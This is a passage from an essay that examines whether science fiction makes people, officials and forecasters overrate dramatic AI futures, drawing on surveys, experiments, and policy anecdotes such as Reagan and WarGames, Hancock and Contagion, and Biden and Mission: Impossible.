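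A later survey asked about something closer to probability. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults rated how likely people were to develop mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable), on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely). How often people watched science fiction didn't directly predict their answers, but how immersed they felt in it did. Compared with no immersion, the highest level was associated with ratings about 0.27 points higher for mind uploading and 0.48 points higher for terraforming.

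Following science and technology news was a stronger predictor than fiction. The highest level of interest, compared with the lowest, was associated with a rise of about 0.87 of a point for each technology. Immersion is also hard to separate from viewing here, because people who hardly ever watched science fiction counted as having no immersion.

Immersion may have made these technologies seem more likely. But people who already thought that terraforming would happen may have found stories about it more gripping, or an enthusiasm for technology may have led people both to enjoy the stories and to believe in the machines. Some invented numbers show how easily an enthusiasm like this could mislead researchers. Suppose 100 people are enthusiasts and 100 are not, and that science fiction has no effect on anyone's beliefs:

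| | Watch science fiction | Don't watch it | Think the technology likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80 | 20 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 20 | 80 | 30% |

Of the 100 people who watch science fiction, 54 think the technology is likely (60% of 80, plus 30% of 20). Of the 100 who don't watch it, 36 do (60% of 20, plus 30% of 80). A survey would show a gap of 18 percentage points, even though the films changed nobody's mind.

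Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as age and education, but not for an enthusiasm they never asked about. Interviewing people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the opinions came first and led people to the films. It doesn't rule out an unmeasured trait that affects both what people watch and how their opinions change.

Surveys can also miss real effects. If frightening films make some viewers more hostile to AI and friendly ones make others less hostile, the average effect across all science fiction viewers could be near zero. Questions about the whole genre don't separate people who love *The Terminator* from people who love the helpful android in *Star Trek*.

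### Opposing something and expecting it

Even a perfect experiment on support for AI wouldn't test good-story bias, because people's attitude to a danger depends on how bad they think it would be as well as how likely. Someone who sees a 1% chance of a devastating robot war might oppose AI just as much as someone who sees a 10% chance of a war a tenth as bad. A film could therefore make someone more hostile to AI by making a war seem worse without making it seem more likely.

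A film can also change attitudes unrelated to prediction. In all three experiments in Jones and Paris's *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), people exposed to dystopian fiction were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to a common assumption, they didn't lose trust in politics or feel more powerless.

In the third experiment, one group was exposed to *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers forced to kill each other on television help start a rebellion. Another group read and watched real news about Thai protesters facing tear gas and water cannons. According to Brewminate's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real World Radicalism*, the *Hunger Games* group was about 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to see violent protest as legitimate, while the news had little effect. So a story can influence people more than news of real events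 does. But the story presumably changed people's views about when rebellion is justified, and nobody asked whether they also thought the events in the story had become more likely.

Researchers can easily ask about likelihood separately from risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, including AI considering humans a threat, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Each person rated 15 of 71 short descriptions. The experts generally thought the developments more likely than the public did, but also less risky, so inferring likelihood from perceived risk would have wrongly suggested that the public thought them more likely. The survey didn't cover what people watched or read.

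In a small experiment reported in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students between four and a half and twelve minutes of an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. In it, a digital copy of a woman's mind learns that she must work as a household assistant, suffers weeks of isolation until she obeys, and then starts work. Students who saw all three parts felt more sympathy for her than those who saw only the first. But both groups gave about the same estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100%, of the chance that sentient AI will exist one day.

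This is what we would expect if fiction changed people's feelings but not their probability estimates. The evidence is weak, though, because every student saw at least the first part, which already introduces a sentient AI. Without a group that saw no film, Brandt couldn't tell whether that part had raised everyone's estimate. The question was also about whether such an AI will exist, while the story is about people mistreating one.

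Other research on AI stories measures readers' feelings rather than their estimates of probability. For example, in an experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, stories with an identifiable victim made readers more concerned because they were more vivid.

The most direct evidence on whether people expect the futures they can picture comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study based on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none studying science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students first imagined a very bad future and a very good one, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

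The students imagined bad futures easily and often drew them from films. One described people fighting robots "when everything is in flames, and you're running away". Another answered "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand in this way, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. Their good futures were shorter and vaguer, such as better healthcare or more security, and they could think of few films to add detail.

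Most of these students did not expect the robot war, although under the simplest version of the availability heuristic they should have, because it was so easy to imagine. They treated films as illustrations, not forecasts, but many thought a milder version of what they had seen could become a real problem. This influence is subtler than the one Bostrom described, and possibly more important. A student who rejects the plot of *The Matrix* but expects a weaker form of machine rule has still chosen which problem to worry about based on the film.

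The interviews can't show how much of this came from films, because there was no group of students who had grown up without them. People may also be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they expect a robot war. And a student can call a future unlikely and still overestimate its probability. For example, someone who gives a robot war a 3% chance when the evidence supports 0.1% has overestimated it thirtyfold.

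### An experiment to test Bostrom's claim

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether familiarity from fiction makes people overestimate the probability of exciting AI futures. To test this, researchers would need to assign stories to participants at random, then ask them how probable they think various futures are, including the dull ones that Bostrom thought people neglect.

Researchers could randomly divide people into five groups. The first would watch a film in which humans win a war against machines. The second would watch an equally well-made film in which people suddenly and permanently lose control of AI, with no fight. The third and fourth would each read a plain summary of one of these plots. The fifth would watch an exciting film unrelated to AI. Everyone would then divide 100 percentage points among four outcomes: a war that humans win, a sudden loss of control, a slow loss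 of influence over human affairs, and no catastrophe. Because the total is fixed, researchers could see which outcomes lose probability when another gains it.

A film can alert people to a possibility they had overlooked, as Vinge's novel did for Wei Dai, and it is reasonable for them to give that possibility some probability afterwards. The groups that read summaries control for this, because a plain summary contains the same idea. If the film raises people's estimate of the chance of a war more than the summary does, the extra rise probably comes from how the film tells the story, which is not evidence about the future.

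In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

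The event was a discussion of arguments, not a film, but it shows that people will answer such a question and that their answers can move within about an hour. The new experiment should include a comparison group, because without one Kestin and Soares couldn't rule out that people gave higher figures because they felt they were supposed to. Participants should write down their own figures, because people at the event chose from ranges as wide as 20 percentage points, which would have hidden many small changes. They should also answer again two weeks later in a survey that doesn't mention the film, so that they are less likely to guess the survey's purpose.

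A useful rule of thumb gives the number of people required for a good (80%) chance of detecting a real difference between two groups:

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 400 people per group, or 2,000 across five groups. With 28 people per group, as in the *Robot and Frank* experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

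They would also need several films of each kind, because one film's effect might depend on something particular to it, such as a charismatic actor. A bigger difficulty is that most adults have already seen machines fight humans on screen many times, so one more battle may change nothing even if the first twenty had a large effect. To avoid this problem, researchers could invent futures that no film has shown and have people read one, three or six stories about each over several weeks. If familiarity matters, people should think the futures they read more stories about are more likely.

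Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, defend a related kind of experiment, in which people experience simulated future technologies and researchers measure their reactions. They think scientists have avoided such experiments because it is hard to be sure the results will apply outside the laboratory, and they recommend immersive methods to make the experiments more realistic. A test of good-story bias would have the same problem, since people may answer more carefully when a researcher asks for a number than when they talk about AI with friends.

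The experiment would support Bostrom if the war film raised people's estimate of the chance of a war more than the summary did, and if part of that increase came from a lower estimate for a sudden loss of control. It would support him further if the film about a sudden loss of control made that outcome seem more likely too, because people could then be neglecting it simply because they rarely see it. But the war film might make a war seem less likely by reminding people how much the idea sounds like a film, as the commenter who lectured on killing machines would predict. In that case, people who followed Bostrom's advice and lowered their estimate of dramatic futures would be correcting in the wrong direction.

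## Has fiction shaped what policymakers fear?

A film can affect policy more by worrying one president, who can direct the whole government to respond, than by shifting a thousand voters' opinions by a point or two. Researchers can't randomly assign presidents to watch particular films, so most of the evidence about policymakers is anecdotal.

The anecdotes mix up agenda effects, in which fiction makes officials attend to a problem, with content effects, in which it changes what they think the problem is. If a minister watches a film about a robot uprising and asks her advisers whether AI is dangerous, that is an agenda effect. If she then spends her budget on defences against robot soldiers, although her advisers are worried about something else, that is a content effect. Good-story bias would show up mainly as a content effect, with officials preparing for exciting disasters and neglecting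 dull ones. Content effects can also be useful, because a story may contain something true that an official's advisers have missed.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenage hacker breaks into the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts World War III. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening. He recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties.

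The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. On the following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

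Vessey came back a week later. "Mr. president," he said, "the problem is much worse than you think."

Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), provided the answer. He knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that those countries could someday do the same to the United States. After months of memos and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984.

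The directive describes government computers and communications as highly susceptible to interception and unauthorised access. It states that foreign nations use these methods extensively and that terrorists and criminals could use them too. It set up a steering group of cabinet members and senior officials, and made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems. Congress objected to giving a spy agency so much power at home. In 1987 it passed a law, promoted by Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, that left the NSA in charge of classified systems and made a civilian agency responsible for most others.

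### Would there have been a directive without the film?

The evidence that Reagan asked the question is good, since he asked it in front of a roomful of people and Kaplan interviewed participants. Showing that the question produced the directive is much harder, because fifteen months passed between the two and other people were already pushing for a similar policy.

*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), a once-secret official history of the NSA, instead credits the directive to a group of National Security Council staff led by Kenneth deGraffenreid. Johnson lists their reasons as Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, the exposure of a spy ring run by John Walker, and fear that outsiders might get into American computers. He doesn't mention the film in that account. But the Walker case can't have been a reason,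 because the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

The government had also been working on the problem for years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1976 directive called for a plan to protect the privacy of everyone who used public telecommunications. President Carter issued another directive, PD-24. NSDD-145 replaced it but ordered officials to continue the programmes begun under it. Johnson describes a 1972 security test in which people at a distant terminal took complete control of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system. The Pentagon opened a computer security centre in January 1981, more than two years before Reagan saw the film.

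Reagan would therefore probably have signed something like NSDD-145 anyway, though perhaps later. Kaplan's more modest claim is easier to defend: the screening brought an old concern of specialists to the attention of the most senior policymakers for the first time. The film would have influenced the agenda even if it only led them to consider the subject a year earlier.

### Was Reagan misled?

The concern came mainly from Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation. In a 1967 paper, he warned that once people could reach a computer from many places, someone with the right skills could get in and look through its files. Around 1980, Lasker and his co-writer Walter Parkes asked him whether a boy with a telephone could plausibly reach NORAD's computer. Ware, who had helped design software for the real one, told them that it was supposed to be closed to outside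 lines, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

The film was a better source on this point than most thrillers because its writers had consulted one of the few people who knew the answer. That made them more likely to show the weakness if it was real. Reagan presumably didn't know this, so if he had simply believed the film, he would have been right about the telephone line by luck. Instead, he took a question from the film and got the answer from someone who could check.

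*WarGames* also depicts a danger that NSDD-145 does not address. In the film, the military has replaced the officers who launch missiles with a computer, which keeps playing a simulated nuclear war even though the missiles are real. NORAD's commander at the time, General James Hartinger, told the film's writers he liked their message about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. But the directive covers spies, intercepted messages and stolen data, not rogue machines or teenage hackers. The specialists who wrote it used their own account of the threat, so there is little sign that the film shaped its content.

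Witnesses disagree about which danger stayed with Reagan. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room at Camp David, remembers everyone sitting quietly after the film until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, referring to the scene in which the hero uses the ring pull from a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone, which the doctor had done himself. Weinberg wrote in the Washington Times (2018) that what troubled Reagan was the possibility of launching nuclear missiles by accident. He said the film hadn't changed Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons but had "reinforced" what he already thought.

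A story with several threats can seem to have predicted, or caused, whichever policy comes next. Kaplan connects *WarGames* to computer security, and Weinberg connects it to arms control. Someone writing today could just as easily connect it to AI.

### Congress and the teenage hacker

The case that fiction's content influenced policymakers is stronger for Congress. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that lawmakers watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on computer crime. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking, which made it a crime to get into certain computers without authorisation.

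The hacker in *WarGames* is an outsider. Two years after the law passed, Congress's technology advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Computer Crime* (1986) that people had exaggerated the importance of teenage hackers. Nearly all experts agreed that break-ins by outsiders mattered far less than abuses by employees authorized to use the computer. A dishonest clerk altering records makes a duller film than a boy who nearly destroys the world, so Bostrom would have predicted that people would neglect the threat from insiders.

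However, lawmakers had other reasons to worry about computer crime. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a bill on it in 1977, and the law that passed in 1984 followed about a decade of discussion. Newspapers also ran many stories about real teenagers who had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre. *Computer Crime* attributes some of the pressure for a law to this coverage. Lawmakers may have shown the clips because they made a familiar worry easy to explain. If so, the film helped them win an argument but did not give them the idea.

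### Nuclear war, a designer virus and a vaccine

The best-known story about film and nuclear policy also involves Reagan. In November 1983, ABC aired *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Reagan saw it a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Montgomery and Nelson count the film among the reasons he was determined to reduce nuclear dangers, along with a Pentagon briefing on the American nuclear war plan and his belief that the Bible foretold a nuclear Armageddon.

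The diary makes the emotional effect fairly certain, but the other influences were stronger or came earlier. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the briefing outline said that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if there was no civil defence. In *Lou Cannon on Ronald Reagan*, the biographer traces Reagan's horror of nuclear war to a "stew of influences" that included science fiction, but dates the decisive moment to July 1979. On a tour of NORAD, Reagan asked what could be done if the Soviets fired a missile at an American city. The commanding general said they could give the city a few minutes' warning. Four years later, a film about the same helplessness could deepen a fear Reagan already had.

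In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. Montgomery and Nelson, citing an earlier academic article, report that President Bill Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading the novel, even though its premise was biologically implausible. The novel may not have caused the increase, because Clinton had other reasons to worry. A Japanese cult had killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also tried to make biological weapons.

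If the novel did influence Clinton, it alerted him to a kind of attack that could happen, even though the virus in the book was impossible. That can turn out well if the response is as general as the lessons of the Dark Winter exercise, but badly if officials buy protection against the book's particular germ. Determining which happened would require comparing the budget with the plot and with what biologists were recommending at the time.

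The clearest report of a content effect comes from Britain. Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* (2011) follows a pandemic from the first infection to the vaccine. In a radio interview in February 2021, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said the film had helped shape his approach to ordering Covid vaccines. He had noticed that the worst conflict in the film comes after scientists produce a vaccine, when people fight over who gets it first, so he wanted enough for everyone. He took a specific lesson from the film about what the problem would be, and it seems to have been a good one.

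The only evidence for this influence is Hancock's own account, and he was describing a popular success. He also said that the film wasn't his main source of advice. *Contagion*, like *WarGames*, drew on specialists. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the virologist Ian Lipkin advised the film-makers to alert people to the danger. Kirby calls this use of frightening films "the WarGames effect". When it works, an official learns from an expert through a story, whose reliability depends on both the expert and the scriptwriter.

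Novelists can also advise a president directly. New America calls Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative arguably the biggest case of science fiction influencing policy. The plan, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", was to shoot down missiles from space. The science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council that sent Reagan reports on space, and he reportedly borrowed some of their language for the 1983 speech announcing the plan. If so, novelists supplied some of the policy's content, but through reports rather than fiction. Others have traced the plan, mainly on the basis of resemblance, to a death ray in a 1940 film starring Reagan or to glass domes in the Martian adventures he read as a boy.

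### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that his science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. He had also questioned technology executives and campaigners about what AI could do. The final review in the Oval Office was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

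Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told reporters that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI. Biden had seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into a fake conversation. The reporters also wrote that Biden and Reed had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. If Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

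In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner collected the headlines that followed. *Deadline* said that Biden's concern about AI "grew" after the film, which is roughly what Reed had said. *Entertainment Weekly* said that Biden had signed the order "after watching" it, which was true chronologically. The *AV Club* said he "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film, which contradicts Reed's statement that Biden was already alarmed.

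The headline of Hagy and Jones's (2023) Fortune article, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, went further still. The article says that the film "helped inspire" the order, but also that the order was months in the making and that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film. Hagy and Jones couldn't establish when he watched it. The film premiered in July 2023, after the White House had published its outline for an "AI Bill of Rights" and Biden's officials had begun meeting the heads of AI companies.

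Drezner found that the articles he collected added nothing about the order to what the Associated Press had already reported. He judged that fake images and voices had affected Biden more than the film had, and guessed that the film had affected Reed more than Biden. He called the result a "stylized fact" with "only the barest modicum of truth value". Drezner isn't hostile to such stories in general, since he has written a book about zombies and international relations and teaches students how popular culture can influence policy.

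The order's contents support him. According to Hagy and Jones, it required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government and called for guidance on labelling AI-generated material. Labelling addresses fake pictures, which have little to do with the film's threat of a machine that sinks submarines. The order's definition of the most powerful models does sound like the film, because it mentions the ability to evade human control through deception. But researchers had been warning officials about that for years, so an order drafted after months of consultation would probably have included it anyway.

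The anecdote spread because it was a good story. It has a president, a film star and a villain, and it gives a complicated decision a single visible cause, while the true account consists mostly of meetings. Bostrom worried that people overrate futures that would make good films, and people seem to do something similar when they explain the past. Anyone who read only the headlines would have believed that American AI policy was based on a Tom Cruise film. That belief is useful to people who think all fear of AI comes from Hollywood, but they would have got it from a good story, much as they think others got their fear of AI.

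The *WarGames* story deserves some of the same suspicion. A president who watches a film, asks a question and changes the law makes a better story than Johnson's account of staff members, embassy security and an earlier directive. But in 1983 Reagan raised the film himself, at work, and a general went away to find the answer to his question. Nobody has reported Biden asking any official a question because of the Entity.

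### What campaigners do with science fiction

Anecdotes about presidents mostly depend on what people remember and choose to tell. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter tried to observe fiction's role in policymaking as it happened, by interviewing leading figures in the campaign to ban autonomous weapons and attending its main events. She noted that scholars often said popular culture affected global policy but rarely looked at what people in politics were doing.

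She was testing and extending "constitutive" theories, which hold that stories affect politics by supplying the ideas and language people use to discuss a problem. This differs from claiming that the film caused the order. Science fiction might matter even if no official ever changed their mind after seeing a film, because it gives everyone the phrase "killer robots" and a picture to go with it.

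Campaigners against autonomous weapons used language that evokes science fiction. Human Rights Watch put "killer robots" in the title of its 2012 report on the weapons, and in 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The phrase "killer robots" may have mattered less than either side supposed, since Young and Carpenter's survey found that it did not make the public more hostile to the weapons.

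Montgomery and Nelson, citing Carpenter's work, say that people on both sides of the debate used science fiction. One side asked about *The Matrix*, and the other replied, "That's science fiction, we don't need to think about that". The same film can therefore draw attention to a subject or give people an excuse to drop it. Scientists who advised on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce what Kirby calls the "giggle factor". He says that people took asteroids more seriously afterwards and that public hearings followed. Robots may have a worse giggle factor than asteroids because the films about them are sillier, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

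Carpenter's method can show how campaigners choose their words and what they hope to achieve with them. It can't show what would have happened without the films, because there was no similar campaign among people unfamiliar with the Terminator to compare it with. Campaigners' use of a film is also evidence only that they think it will persuade officials, and they may be wrong.

### Synthetic experiences

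In a 2017 article, *Synthetic Experiences*, the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argued that people can learn from fiction about world politics much as they learn from events they have lived through. A synthetic experience is the impression a story leaves, which a person may later draw on as if it were a memory. It can change or reinforce people's beliefs, or displace knowledge from more reliable sources. Daniel and Musgrave thought this happens to leaders as well as to the public.

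One of their main examples was the thriller writer Tom Clancy. Montgomery and Nelson, following them, report that Reagan read Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, to prepare for his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. On 11 September 2001, broadcasters interviewed Clancy as an expert on terrorism, because in another of his novels someone crashes an airliner into the Capitol.

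The theory helps explain why a president with access to every intelligence report would turn to a novel. Reports describe what has happened, so Reagan could not learn from them what a war with the Soviet Union in Europe would be like. Officials thinking about advanced AI are in a similar position, because they have plenty of films to draw on but had very few real cases until recently.

But the theory is hard to refute, because it treats a change in an official's beliefs after a film as the film's effect and a lack of change as reinforcement. Only displacement makes a risky prediction, because it requires an official who had better information and stopped relying on it. Neither of the *WarGames* accounts describes such an official. Latham knew more than the film's writers about what foreign spies could do, and the directive was based on that knowledge.

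Officials may now get synthetic experiences of AI from forecasters as well as from Hollywood. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems escape human control. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, and that one difficulty was whether China would pause too.

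Vance's unprompted, on-the-record mention of *AI 2027* is good evidence that a detailed scenario reached a very senior official, but poor evidence that it changed his mind. Competition with China is central to the plot, and Vance was already talking about it before the scenario came out. He might have got the idea of a race from the scenario, or the scenario might have matched what he already believed.

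### The films nobody mentions

The table sorts the main cases by the effect that the evidence supports best.

| Story and audience | What followed | Who reports the link | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, Reagan | A question to Vessey, then NSDD-145 | Participants, interviewed by Kaplan | Agenda: strong evidence for the question, weak for the directive |
| *WarGames*, Congress | A law against hacking | New America | Possibly content, but hard to separate from news coverage |
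| *The Day After*, Reagan | Efforts to reduce nuclear dangers | Reagan's diary; Montgomery and Nelson | Reinforced an existing fear |
| *The Cobra Event*, Clinton | More spending on biodefence | Montgomery and Nelson, at second hand | Agenda, with strong rival causes |
| *Contagion*, Hancock | A large vaccine order | Hancock | Content, on his word alone |
| *Dead Reckoning*, Biden | An executive order on AI | Reed, who watched it with him | At most, slightly reinforced an existing worry |

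There is better evidence that fiction influences which issues officials pay attention to than that it influences what they believe about those issues. In most of these cases, fiction added to concerns that officials or their advisers already had. None of these cases shows an official adopting a false account of AI from a film and acting on it.

This may be partly because agenda effects are easier to see. If a film leads an official to ask a question, people in the room remember it, and there may be a memo in an archive. But an official may not notice picking up an assumption from a film, and nobody writes it down. An adviser who pictures AI danger as a machine that suddenly wakes up and attacks will ask about that and not about slower dangers. Officials also have reason to keep quiet about films that impressed them, since Reagan's audience smirked at him. So there may be more content effects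 than the anecdotes suggest.

On the other hand, people still tell these anecdotes because something happened afterwards. The Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched during his presidency has about 360 entries and may be incomplete, since Widescreenings' *When the Reagans screened ‘Reds’ at the White House with Warren Beatty* notes that *The Day After* isn't on it. Weinberg, who saw hundreds of films with the Reagans, said *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking. In June 1986, for example, Reagan watched *Short Circuit*, in which lightning brings a military robot to life and the army tries to destroy it. Nobody tells that story, because no directive on robots is known to have followed.

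With so many films, some are bound to resemble a later policy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each screening had a 1% chance of resembling, by coincidence, something the government did over the next two years. The chance of at least one such match among 360 screenings would be:

1 − 0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 97%

On average there would be three or four. Reagan watched *Red Dawn*, about a Soviet invasion of the United States, on 7 September 1984, ten days before he signed a directive to protect American computers from foreign spies. If he had never seen *WarGames*, somebody might have credited *Red Dawn* with prompting the directive instead.

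Reagan's question to Vessey can't be explained by coincidence, because Reagan said he was asking about the film. When the only evidence is that a policy followed a film, coincidence could explain most of the case. To find out how often fiction influences officials, a researcher would have to start with every film on a list like the Reagan Library's and search the archives for questions, memos and spending that mention it. The researcher would also have to publish the searches that found nothing, which would be most of them.

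## Do experts and forecasters overrate vivid scenarios?

Reagan could ask people who understood computer security whether *WarGames* was realistic. Consulting experts this way works only if they are harder to sway with a good story than the officials who ask them. Experts know more facts that count against an unrealistic story, but they also have more material for building a convincing one. Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters committed the conjunction fallacy, so knowledge doesn't give complete protection.

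### Imagining and explaining

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even to people who haven't seen it in a film. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people tended to expect the result they had imagined, although he had told them nothing new about the campaign.

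Explaining an event has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a particular event, such as a suicide attempt, might later have happened in the patient's life. They then rated that event as more likely than people who hadn't explained it did, even if they knew the researchers had made it up.

The effect can also reverse. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined catching a version with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to get it than students who had only read about it. Students who tried to imagine vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, found this difficult and thought they were less likely to get it. So a forecaster who tries to picture sudden human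 extinction, and can picture almost nothing, may end up thinking it less likely, which is close to what Bostrom feared.

Writing a story may affect people more than reading one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested the next few words. One experiment (1,007 people) used a 14-month wait for a specialist caused by cuts to medical training, and the other (894 people) used a cyberattack that disabled satellites. The writers felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story about it, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The personal details could explain this just as well as the act of writing, and a risk can feel close without seeming probable. But a forecaster who spends months on a scenario imagines it far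 more than these people did in a few minutes.

### Tetlock's foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes were better forecasters and learned more from their mistakes. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required and hedgehogs by 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. If an expert should have dropped from 80% confidence in a theory to 60%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 68% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%.

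Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, to see whether scenarios would help them think more openly. In one exercise, they considered how Canada might break up if Quebec seceded. The Maritimes might stay close to Ontario, for instance, while Alberta explored ties with the United States. The economist Bryan Caplan recounted on Econlib (2006) that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Tetlock attributed this to the vivid images and plausible plots, which make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

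Canada's survival doesn't prove that anyone's estimate was too high, since likely things sometimes don't happen. But Tetlock also found a mistake he could identify without knowing the outcome. After imagining the scenarios, people gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, even though the futures covered every possibility and only one could happen. They had raised their estimates for the futures they imagined without lowering the others enough.

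Foxes who specialised in the subject made this mistake most. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities. The foxes' willingness to change their minds usually helped them, but here it may have led them to treat scenarios they had imagined as new evidence. The hedgehogs' stubbornness would have hurt their forecasts if Canada had broken up, so these results don't mean that forecasters should refuse to consider strange futures.

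### Knowing the subject

Some newer evidence suggests that familiarity with a subject makes people harder to sway. In the experiment on medical training, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that writing a personal story, rather than reading the expert's, increased closeness by 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding but by only 0.16 among those who knew more. At the Harvard event on AI risk, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of attendees with little prior familiarity raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered it.

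These results are compatible with Tetlock's. The Harvard experts were listening to other people's arguments, many of them probably familiar, while Tetlock's experts were inventing routes to a future themselves. Knowledge may help people resist someone else's story while giving them better material for their own. None of these studies compared the two situations directly, so this is only a possible explanation.

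Experts can also be overconfident without any story. In a survey of national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that statements the officials considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Of these officials, 96% would have performed better if they had been less certain in every judgment. People this overconfident are unlikely to notice when a scenario has raised their estimate by a few more points.

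### Surprise attacks at RAND

An organisation's scenarios can be unbalanced even if each analyst is careful. For example, 90% of RAND's 1960 nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack. Montgomery and Nelson report that Kanwisher thought this kind of emphasis had distorted strategic priorities at the expense of likelier, less flashy scenarios.

This doesn't show that RAND's analysts thought a surprise attack was 90% likely, or even that they overestimated its chances. They may have studied it so often because it would have been the hardest kind of attack to survive. A planner can reasonably spend most of their time on a 1% risk if the harm would be severe enough.

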